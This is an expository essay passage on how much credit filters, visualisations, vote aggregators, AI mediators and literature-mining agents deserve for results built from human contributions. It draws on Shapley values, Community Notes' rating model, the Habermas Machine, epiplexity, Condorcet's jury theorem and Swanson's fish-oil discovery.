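With *r* = 0.5, the filter's top-scoring draft out of 1,000 is only 1.62 standard deviations above the average, hardly better than a perfect filter's choice out of ten. Extra drafts don't help if *r* is zero, because the filter is choosing at random, or if σ is zero, because all the drafts are equally good and even a perfect filter can't improve on the average. The improvement depends on the filter's accuracy multiplied by the variety in what people wrote, so it is hard to say how much comes from each.

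### Dividing the credit

Suppose a system gets the following scores out of 100:

| | Good filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good inputs | 100 | 40 |
| Poor inputs | 20 | 10 |

In the substitution test, replacing the good inputs with poor ones lowers the score by 80 points, and replacing the good filter with a random one lowers it by 60. These losses add up to 140, but the system with two good parts scores only 90 points more than the one with two bad parts. Starting from the bad system's score of 10, good inputs alone add 30 points and a good filter alone adds 10. The other 50 appear only when both parts are good, so the substitution test counts them twice.

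The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the parts could arrive. If the good inputs come first they add 30 points, and if they come second they add 80. The filter adds 10 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second. The shares are therefore

$$\text{inputs: } \frac{30 + 80}{2} = 55, \qquad \text{filter: } \frac{10 + 60}{2} = 35$$

and they add up to 90. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other method meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them is that two contributors who make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.

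Even so, the 55 and 35 depend on how we divide the joint points, while the four scores are facts about the system. With two parts, the Shapley value always divides the joint points equally, here 25 each. Dividing them in proportion to what each part achieves alone, three to one, would give the inputs 67.5 and the filter 22.5. Someone could also argue that because people wrote the answers before the filter existed, the inputs should get 30 and the filter 60. The scores don't show which division is right. The shares also depend on which "poor" inputs are used for comparison. If they were random letters instead of weak answers, even a good filter might score only 10 with them, and the Shapley shares would become 60 and 30.

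Whoever runs the system doesn't need to settle this. If the inputs are already good and the filter is random, a better filter is worth 60 points, which is enough to decide what to work on. In the dispute about borrowed intelligence, however, the filter's 35 points are not necessarily added intelligence. Even when a filter deserves a large share of the credit, most of that share may belong to other people. The ability of Reddit's comment ranking to tell good comments from bad ones comes mostly from voters. PageRank's ability to rank pages comes from the people who made links and from the formula's designers.

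In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, Fulbright (2022) describes a simpler way to compare contributions, which is to divide the machine's cognitive work by the human's. A ratio above 1 means the machine does more. But this treats the total as a sum of two separate amounts, with no joint part like the 50 points above. Fulbright also concedes that the two amounts are so hard to measure that the ratio is useless in practice, and measures results instead.

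In the experiment that followed, students had ten minutes to suggest ways of stopping broken clay targets from harming the grass at a shooting range. Some got general hints, such as "use a disposable object", from a method based on a study of millions of patents. Fulbright chose hints that would steer students towards changing the targets themselves, and scored answers by whether they did so. Students with hints did 74 per cent better on this measure. The result illustrates how much well-chosen human material can help, but it doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the students, to the inventors behind the patents or to Fulbright.

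Fulbright also describes Ashby's idea as one in which the human does all the thinking. This doesn't fit Ashby's own book, in which he asks whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

### Block's machine and its programmers

Ned Block's conversation machine, which replies by looking up stored conversations, is a problem for Ashby because it selects so well. Block supposed there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, and picking one takes nearly 5,000 bits of information. The machine always ends up with a sensible one, so by Ashby's standard it shows the equivalent of high intelligence.

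The programmers did almost all of the difficult selection before anyone switched the machine on. They went through the possible conversations and kept those in which one side's replies made sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block gives them the credit because their selection lets the machine choose at random among the conversations that fit the exchange so far and still reply sensibly.

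In a footnote, however, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers to credit. The machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and the programmers only explain why its replies are good anyway. This weakens the borrowed-intelligence argument more than Block's remark about programmers supports it. Tracing a tool's good results to people shows where the results came from, but on Block's view, whether the tool is intelligent depends on its processing. A tool with rich enough processing could be intelligent even if all its inputs came from people.

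Some critics say the machine is impossible, since the list would have more entries than the universe has particles. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. That answers the objection to his philosophical point, but it also means the machine is a poor guide to real ones. Nobody could build the full list, so a real machine that conversed sensibly about anything for an hour would have to do something other than look up whole conversations.

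Daniel Dennett proposed changing the definition so that an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the computing needed. Block answers that this change concedes his point, since it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He adds that the condition is ambiguous. If it means putting off the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, and if it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not. Another objection is that the machine fails once a conversation exceeds the length its programmers planned for. Block replies that people have limits too, and few could keep up a conversation for ninety years.

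Dennett's condition is still useful for judging filters, because if a tool handles new cases well with limited storage, people cannot have worked out all its answers beforehand.

### Whether the person who approves the output does the thinking

The writer Dan Davies wants to bring back Ashby's term "intelligence amplification". In *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, Davies says that Ashby saw discrimination as the key feature of intelligence, and that Ashby's 1956 paper anticipated many of the problems of large language models. In 2026 Davies went on to ask whether people should use Ashby's term instead of "artificial intelligence".

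Davies points out that any automated process has to stop at some point, and somebody then has to decide whether it has succeeded, and either accept the output or adjust something and start again. So there is always a human in the loop, and designers can only choose where to put that person and how often to call on them. On this view, AI saves the decider's time by organising the available material and offering the candidates most likely to be accepted. Davies sees this as a continuation of older techniques for saving decision-makers' time, such as collecting and tabulating data to make it as useful as possible.

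Davies makes an exception for mathematical proof. When a computer can check every step, the process could end without human approval, except perhaps to confirm that the problem solved is the one somebody posed, which Davies calls a quibble. Davies thinks this exception shows how unusual theorem proving is, and warns that progress there may not carry over to other fields.

The exception seems to be wider than that. The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself without anyone accepting or rejecting the results. A thermostat also works without anyone approving each adjustment. People chose the goal in both cases, but choosing a goal is different from judging each result. Davies's claim is much more convincing for work such as writing a report or planning a project, where no fixed test can determine whether the result is good enough.

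Even there, the need for a final decision doesn't show who did the thinking. A director might choose which roads to build from a ranked list prepared by two analysts or by a computer. The director's decision is the same in either case, and nobody would say the director had done all the thinking if the analysts had prepared the list. Davies's argument establishes that a person controls what happens to the output, but not that the competence in the output came from that person.

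By Ashby's measure, accepting or rejecting a single proposal supplies at most one bit. Someone who approves 99 proposals out of 100 supplies only about 0.08 bits per decision on average. Even one bit can take a lot of thought, since an engineer may need weeks to decide whether a bridge design is safe. How much the approver improves the result depends on how well they can tell good proposals from bad ones, which is the *r* in the best-of-*n* calculation. If *r* is zero, the approver has the final say but does not improve the result.

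*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to expect many approvers to do badly. AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree more readily with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers sometimes trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, but these are familiar problems with automation.

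The problem can also get worse with use. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. Someone who approves an agent's code for a year may become less able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make people think before approving, rotating reviewers, and practice that keeps reviewers' skills up. With measures like these, an approver might do a substantial part of the thinking, but the approval itself wouldn't show whether they had.

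## What a new view of the same material contributes

A view renderer can show everything it receives, without leaving items out as a filter does or adding any of its own. A game that Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, described in 1969 suggests that such a renderer can still contribute thought.

### Simon's number game

Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can go to only one player. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose Ann takes 2, Ben takes 7 and Ann takes 4. Ann could now win with 9 (2 + 4 + 9), so Ben takes it. Ann then takes 8, and Ben has lost, because she can finish with either 5 (2 + 8 + 5) or 3 (4 + 8 + 3) and he can block only one. Most people would find this hard to see coming, because they would have to keep checking sums in their heads.

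Now put the numbers in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

$$\begin{array}{|c|c|c|}\hline 2 & 7 & 6 \\ \hline 9 & 5 & 1 \\ \hline 4 & 3 & 8 \\ \hline \end{array}$$

There are eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9, and they are exactly the eight lines of the square, so the game is noughts and crosses. Ann won by taking three corners, a trap many children know. Ben should have started with 5, the centre.

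The square makes the information in the rules easier to use, because a player can look for lines instead of adding. It contains no new information, since anyone could work it out from the rules. Simon and Jill Larkin later made the general point that two representations can contain the same information but differ greatly in how much computation people need to use it.

The substitution test works here too, and it shows that the layout matters a great deal even though every layout has the same nine numbers. If the numbers are arranged like a telephone keypad, with 1, 2 and 3 along the top, only four of the eight lines add up to 15. A player who trusted that grid would chase lines that don't win and miss half the real threats. Of the 362,880 ways to arrange the numbers, only eight work, and they are all rotations or reflections of the square above. By Ashby's measure, selecting any one of those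 eight from all the possible arrangements takes about 15.5 bits.

The player still has to play well, and the paper only holds the numbers in place. The insight that the winning sums form lines belongs to whoever first noticed it. Chinese mathematicians knew the square many centuries before Simon. A defender of the borrowed-intelligence argument can accept all this, because the credit still goes to people. It would be less clear who deserved the credit if a computer had tried all 362,880 arrangements and found the square before anyone knew it existed. The search would be very simple, but a person would not have discovered the square.

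### Tools that change how people think

A player who has seen the square once can picture it and play without paper. Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to produce gains of this kind. In 1962 he proposed a research programme for "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant making people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, rather than looking for "isolated clever tricks", and expected computers to give people new ways of arranging symbols outside their heads.

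The physicist and writer Nielsen (2015), in notes on Engelbart's paper, illustrates the idea with 427 × 784. Few people can do this in their heads, but with pencil and paper they can break it into nine single-digit multiplications and some addition. The improvement comes from a method that puts intermediate results where the person can see them, since the pencil and paper do no arithmetic and the person is no better at mental arithmetic than before.

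Engelbart also thought that complex skills are built from simpler ones, so a small change in a basic skill could improve everything that depends on it. Nielsen gives the example of Scrivener, a writing program that separates research notes from the draft. A disciplined writer could do that by hand, but Scrivener's designers built this good habit into the layout, which makes it hard to avoid. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help people build still better ones, and in 2008 there was a dispute over whether such gains compound. Nielsen cautions that a committed person with bad tools often achieves more than an uncommitted person with great ones.

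*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two uses of computers. In cognitive outsourcing, a person asks a computer a question, such as what the best move is in a Go position, and gets an answer. In cognitive transformation, the person learns new representations and operations to think with, as Photoshop users do when they think in terms of layers.

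Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of a letter measuring 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts from the web can produce a close approximation from just 40 numbers. To make a bolding tool, Carter and Nielsen took some bold fonts and some regular ones, averaged the 40 numbers within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a little of this difference to any font makes it bolder. If *z* stands for a font's 40 numbers, then roughly

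$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,(\bar{z}_{\text{bold}} - \bar{z}_{\text{regular}})$$

where the user sets α with a slider.

When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner edges more slowly than the outer ones, so the hole at the top stays open and the letter stays legible. Simply thickening every stroke would soon fill in the hole. Professional designers make the same adjustments, and the network learned them from the designers' fonts without anyone writing the rule into the program. It also had plenty of faults, such as leaving the tail off many capital Qs. The same method can also learn incidental patterns in the data. In some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling.

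Carter and Nielsen present the font tool as a case of transformation, but it seems closer to outsourcing. They concede that principles like keeping the hole open are only implicit in the model, so someone can drag the slider and get a good bold A without ever learning why the crossbar moved. One test is whether the user keeps the advantage when the tool is taken away. A player who has seen the magic square does, but the essay gives no evidence that font users would.

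A better example in the same essay is Richard Feynman's diagrams of how light and matter interact. When Feynman and Julian Schwinger presented their rival methods at a workshop in 1948, physicists acclaimed Schwinger's algebra but found the diagrams mystifying. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but physicists who learned the diagrams came to find them more powerful. As with the magic square, a new representation made people better at using the same material, though only after considerable effort here.

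### A map of opinions

People had found the magic square and Feynman's diagrams before others could use them. But Polis, a program for large public consultations, draws a picture that depends on how participants vote, so nobody has seen it before. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) present the program as a way to make deliberation work for large numbers of people.

Polis participants write short statements about a topic and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The votes go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. If there are 100 statements, each person's votes are a point in a space with 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture. Principal component analysis finds the flat surface through this space on which the points remain as spread out as possible. Polis plots people on that surface, and those who vote alike usually end up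 close together. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* warns that the axes don't stand for any particular statement.

A method called k-means then sorts people into groups. It starts with a few provisional centres and assigns everyone to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Polis also looks for statements that have support in every group. Suppose 90 people are in one group and 10 in another. In the large group, 88 people agree with statement A and 63 with statement B. In the small group, one person agrees with A and seven with B. A simple count puts A first, with 89 per cent agreement against 70 per cent for B. But if we multiply the shares that agree in each group, which is roughly how Polis measures consensus, A scores about 0.10 and B scores 0.49. B is the better candidate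 for common ground, which no participant could have known from their own votes.

The map also reflects its designers' choices. Reducing 100 dimensions to two hides some disagreements. K-means will divide points into any chosen number of groups, even when the points have no natural clusters, so coloured groups on a map are not enough to show that the public is split into camps.

### Notes that opponents both find helpful

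Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched as Birdwatch in 2021, is designed to find agreement across divides without sorting people into groups. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note appears publicly if enough contributors from what X calls "different points of view" rate it as helpful.

The program has to work out people's points of view from their ratings alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed the method at Twitter, count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and later work counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. They predict the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

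$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is higher for users who tend to rate generously. The viewpoint term *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is positive when the user and the note are on the same side of an axis and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness beyond what generosity and shared viewpoint explain. A note is "currently rated helpful" if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and "currently rated not helpful" if it is at most −0.08. Notes in between need more ratings.

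A computer finds the values that minimise

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The last two terms penalise large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. So the program explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can.

To see the effect, suppose that the baseline is 0.5 and that all raters are equally generous and sit at either +1 or −1 on the axis. If ten raters at +1 all call a note helpful, the best fit gives it a viewpoint of about 0.42 and a helpfulness of only 0.08, so it stays hidden. If five raters from each side call it helpful, viewpoint can't explain the ratings. The note's helpfulness comes out at about 0.49, and it appears. Both notes have ten favourable ratings out of ten. (The real program estimates the raters' positions at the same time as the notes'.)

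The program then drops raters who often disagreed with its first set of labels and authors whose notes did badly, and fits the model again. In 2022 these filters removed about half the raters. X has since added more models and checks, including a requirement that a note's viewpoint be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with Twitter's original rule, under which a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be helpful. In a survey, people who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the new kind of method, the figure was 41 per cent. Republicans found the new method's choices about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about three. A later survey of the version Twitter adopted put the reduction in agreement at about 26 per cent, so the 41 per cent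 estimate may be too high. Still, both rules used the same notes and ratings, so the improvement came from the rule.

Each rater gave only a personal opinion of each note. Only the combined ratings show when people who usually disagree both found a note helpful, and nobody told the program which raters were on which side. But the designers decided to look for this kind of agreement, and the rest is calculation that others can repeat. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the published algorithm and got the same status for 99.7 per cent of notes. The credit therefore divides much as it did for PageRank, except that the program's estimate of who disagrees with whom came from neither the designers nor any one contributor. That estimate is a modest piece of added competence, but opponents' agreement that a note is helpful does not establish that the note is true.

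The designers also decided how many kinds of disagreement the program could represent. They used one axis because they had little data and a second barely improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second axis now helps. On a later set of ratings, the typical error on ratings the model had not seen was 0.377 with no viewpoint axis, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two. A third axis made almost no difference. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, though the second label is less certain.

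They also ran a version of the substitution test by shuffling the ratings at random. The second axis then did not improve predictions, but the two axes still split the variation evenly, much as they had with the real data. A fitted picture can look just as structured when the data contain no real pattern, so it has to be tested on whether it predicts something new.

A note that divides people by trust in institutions looks, on the single axis, like a weakly partisan note that few people like much. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from the middle. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding the second axis would not by itself get the notes furthest from the middle published, because their helpfulness scores are low with one axis or two. But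 the single axis does not show that one side finds these notes helpful.

Changing the view may also change what people contribute. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after Twitter adopted the new rule in February 2022. Afterwards, contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Other things were changing on the site, so the rule may not be the cause. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 160 notes the difference could easily have been due to chance.

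### When the tool writes the text

Unlike Polis and Community Notes, which leave people's words unchanged, the Habermas Machine writes new text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

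In the experiments, groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words. A language model turned these opinions into 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and the program held a simulated election to pick a winner. It repeated this to produce several statements, which the participants ranked themselves. They then privately wrote criticisms of the top statement, and the program used these to draft revised versions for another vote.

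Part of this machine is a filter, since choosing one of 16 candidates is a 4-bit selection. But the votes in the simulated election are predictions by the smaller model, which the researchers trained on rankings by earlier participants. The model therefore extends people's judgements to statements they have never read.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by having one member of each of 75 groups write the group's statement. These mediators had instructions and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly once the analysis allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the opinions. The machine's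 advantage over these amateurs was modest, but it means the machine was doing something that people find difficult.

Another comparison suggests that combining people's opinions into a statement has an effect that displaying them does not. In the main experiments, groups moved towards agreement, as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, their level of agreement did not measurably change. The writer didn't have to be a machine, since an exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator had written the winning statement.

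The machine's statements mostly stayed within the range of views it received. Tessler and colleagues used another language model to place each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and 96 per cent of the group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in their group. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, matching their 29 per cent share of participants, and 0.36 after criticism. The machine therefore supplied the wording and the balance between positions that came largely from the participants.

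This breaks the first premise of the argument about filters, that people made every item shown. A bad draft can attribute to a group a view that none of its members holds, whereas a bad ranking can bury someone's opinion but still shows only sentences that people wrote. The participants' votes guard against this, though less well than writing the statement themselves would. The machine also doesn't check facts, so opinions based on false information can produce a misleading statement. Anyone can read the penalties in the Community Notes formula, but nobody chose 0.36 as the weight for minorities. It resulted from training and from what participants wrote, and the researchers had to measure it afterwards.

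Later commentary has been interested but cautious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models do such tasks, so a lot depends on this one study. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The experiments left out most of these relationships. Participants wrote in private and never had to put an opponent's view into their own words, a part of deliberation that the machine did for them. In two-thirds of discussions, participants said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They had apparently taken something from it, but their answers don't show whether they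 could have explained the other side's reasons.

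## How rearranged material can yield something no contributor knew

The Habermas Machine's statements mostly stayed within the range of opinions people had given it. A theorem from information theory seems to show that every tool working on human material has a similar limit. This theorem is the best formal support for the view that all of such a tool's intelligence comes from people.

### The data-processing inequality

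Let *X* be some fact about the world, *Y* everything that people have contributed to a tool, and *Z* the tool's output, which it computes from *Y* alone. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports how a fair coin landed. The toss has one bit of uncertainty, and the report removes about 0.53 of it. An analyst who has only the report can chart it or run it through a neural network, but the output will still carry at most 0.53 bits about the coin.

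Clever design can't get a program round this theorem, but the theorem supports the borrowing view less than it first appears to. *Y* stands for all the contributions together, so the output can carry far more than any one contributor knew. The inequality also stops applying once the tool has another source of information, as Ashby's thermostat does when it reads the temperature. And mutual information doesn't measure how hard it is to work something out.

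Prime numbers show how much this last point matters. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications. The product has only one pair of prime factors, so in information theory's terms, anyone who has the product already has the factors. But finding them by trying every number up to 10¹⁰⁰, at a trillion a second, would take about 10⁸⁸ seconds. Much better methods can factor products of this length, but the work still rises steeply as the numbers get longer.

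Someone who writes down a random 200-digit number determines its factors without knowing what they are. If a computer then finds the factors, the writer learns something new, even though the computer has added no information in the theorem's sense.

### What a reasoner with limited time can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes this work into account. Imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. One way is to send a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections for whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program is worth sending if it shortens the corrections by more than its own extra length. Finzi and colleagues add the condition that the program must run within a time limit *T*. The best program is then

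$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\ \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

where *X* is now the data, 𝒫 with the subscript *T* is the set of programs that meet the time limit, |*P*| is a program's length in bits, and *P*(*X*) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure a reasoner with that much time can find. The expected length of the corrections is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random.

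A record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives heads and tails equal odds, and the corrections have to specify every toss. A string that repeats 01 forever also has very little epiplexity, and it needs almost no corrections. English text has more structure, so a longer program can reduce the corrections by more than the length it adds.

To see whether plain calculation can produce structure, Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each of which is on or off. At every step, each cell changes according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows and trained neural networks to predict the row after 48 steps. They estimated epiplexity from how much the networks' predictions improved in training. Three rules gave very different results:

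| Rule | A cell's next state | The networks' predictions | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | Became accurate quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is on | Made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | Kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

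Under rule 15, 48 steps shift the row 48 places along, so there is little to learn. Rule 54 is no more complicated than rule 30, but it produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can predict a good deal by learning how they behave. The rule's definition does not include these patterns, and a person could choose the rule without knowing about them.

In all three cases, the first row and the rule determine the last row. Esposito's claim that no algorithm can generate possibilities not implicit in its data is therefore true of all three, so it does not help distinguish them. A learner's time limit also affects what it can find. A program with time to carry out all 48 steps would predict rule 30 perfectly.

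Even reordering the material can change what a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict, because the network has to work out how the players could have reached that position, and it also had higher epiplexity. After some further training, both kinds of network did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were better at judging which side was ahead.

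High epiplexity does not guarantee that what a learner extracts will be useful, as Finzi and colleagues stress. A defender of the borrowing view can rightly add that people played all the chess games, so the material came from them. But a learner may still get something out of the material that nobody knew, and how often that happens depends on the kind of case.

### Majority votes

Voting needs hardly any computation, but it can produce a verdict much more reliable than any one voter. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about this in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

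$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent. If *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

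The gain comes entirely from errors cancelling. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a single vote provides about 0.03 bits of information about the truth, while the majority verdict of 101 voters provides about 0.85. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the 101 votes together contain slightly more information than the verdict, which omits the size of the majority.

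The borrowing view can reasonably reply that about 60 of the 101 voters already had the right answer, and that counting votes takes no skill. But no voter had a good reason to be 98 per cent confident in that answer.

The same arithmetic makes a crowd less reliable than a single member if its members are usually wrong. When each of 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

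Secret ballots stop people from copying one another, but they do not make votes independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Voters may still share errors because they read the same evidence, learned the same way of thinking about it, or sat in the same hot, noisy room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence violates Condorcet's independence assumption in arguably every courtroom.

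Suppose the evidence is sound in three-quarters of trials, and each juror is then right 70 per cent of the time. In the remaining quarter it is misleading, and each juror is right only 30 per cent of the time. Each juror is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a jury of three is now right about 64 per cent of the time, and a jury of 101 about 75 per cent. Adding another thousand jurors would not help, because a large jury is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. This fits a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), under which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

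Their result requires voters' accuracy to be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Otherwise, a crowd can do worse than its members even when they are right more often than not. Suppose 40 per cent of questions are easy and each voter gets 90 per cent of them right, while the other 60 per cent are tricky and each voter gets only 40 per cent right. Each voter is again right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority vote among 101 of them is right only about 41 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the tricky ones wrong.

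A smaller majority is some warning of error here, since about 91 of the 101 voters agree on an easy question and only about 61 on a tricky one. In the jury example, the size of the majority gives no warning, because about 71 of 101 jurors agree both when the evidence is sound and when it is misleading. Community Notes uses further information about the voters to reduce the effect of shared errors. It looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes, but this cannot help when people on both sides have been misled in the same way.

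### Papers that nobody had put together

Joining facts from different sources can produce a claim that nobody has made, unlike a majority vote, which always gives an answer that some voters already gave. Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, thought that specialists who never read one another's work might have published separate parts of discoveries without anyone noticing. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he called this "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1986 he used the idea to propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold can cut off the blood supply to the fingers.

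*EpiphaNet* sets out Swanson's reasoning. In the literature on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and less flexible red blood cells. He then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, tend to clump together in Raynaud's patients, and that fish oil reduces this. Swanson analysed the titles by hand.

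The conclusion was uncertain because thick blood could have been a side effect of the disease, in which case thinning it might not have helped. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) tested the treatment on 32 patients, who took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold stopped the blood flow in a finger rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the 11 taking fish oil stopped having attacks in the test at six or twelve weeks, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

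The trial was small, and the comparison of five patients with one only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it still supports Swanson's proposal for one group of patients. It also shows where the data-processing inequality matters in practice, because the trial supplied information that rearranging the older papers could not.

Swanson made a real contribution by joining facts that other people had discovered, though the borrowing view can reply that Swanson was also a person. Two literatures can share a great many terms, and most of the resulting links are of no interest. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible links to Raynaud's by the number of connections they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and a more elaborate measure put it 1,512th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came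 166th and 458th on the same two measures. By Ashby's measure, picking one candidate out of 1,025 takes about 10 bits. Swanson's reasoning about what thickens and thins the blood supplied those bits, which a plain count of connections did not.

Newer systems do more of the joining themselves. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked Robin, a set of language-model agents, for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to engulf waste, which they do less well in people with the disease. It then drew on about 400 more papers to suggest 30 drugs, and a language model ranked them by comparing them in pairs. People tested five of the leading suggestions on cells in the laboratory. The compound Y-27632 helped the cells, and Robin used the results to propose further drugs. The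 best of the ten that people tested next was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Robin's analysis found that ripasudil made the cells engulf 7.5 times as much material, while a human analysis found 1.75 times as much. Both found an improvement, but the gap is too large to rely on Robin's figure without checking it. A result in laboratory cells is also weak evidence that the drug would save anyone's sight.

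Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first lead to a single paper, which had shown that Y-27632 helped human eye cells that were poor at engulfing waste. As with Swanson, the new step was to connect a known effect with a disease. The borrowing view explains this lead well, except that a program made the connection. It explains ripasudil less well, because Robin proposed it after receiving new information that came from cells, in experiments people ran after the papers were written.

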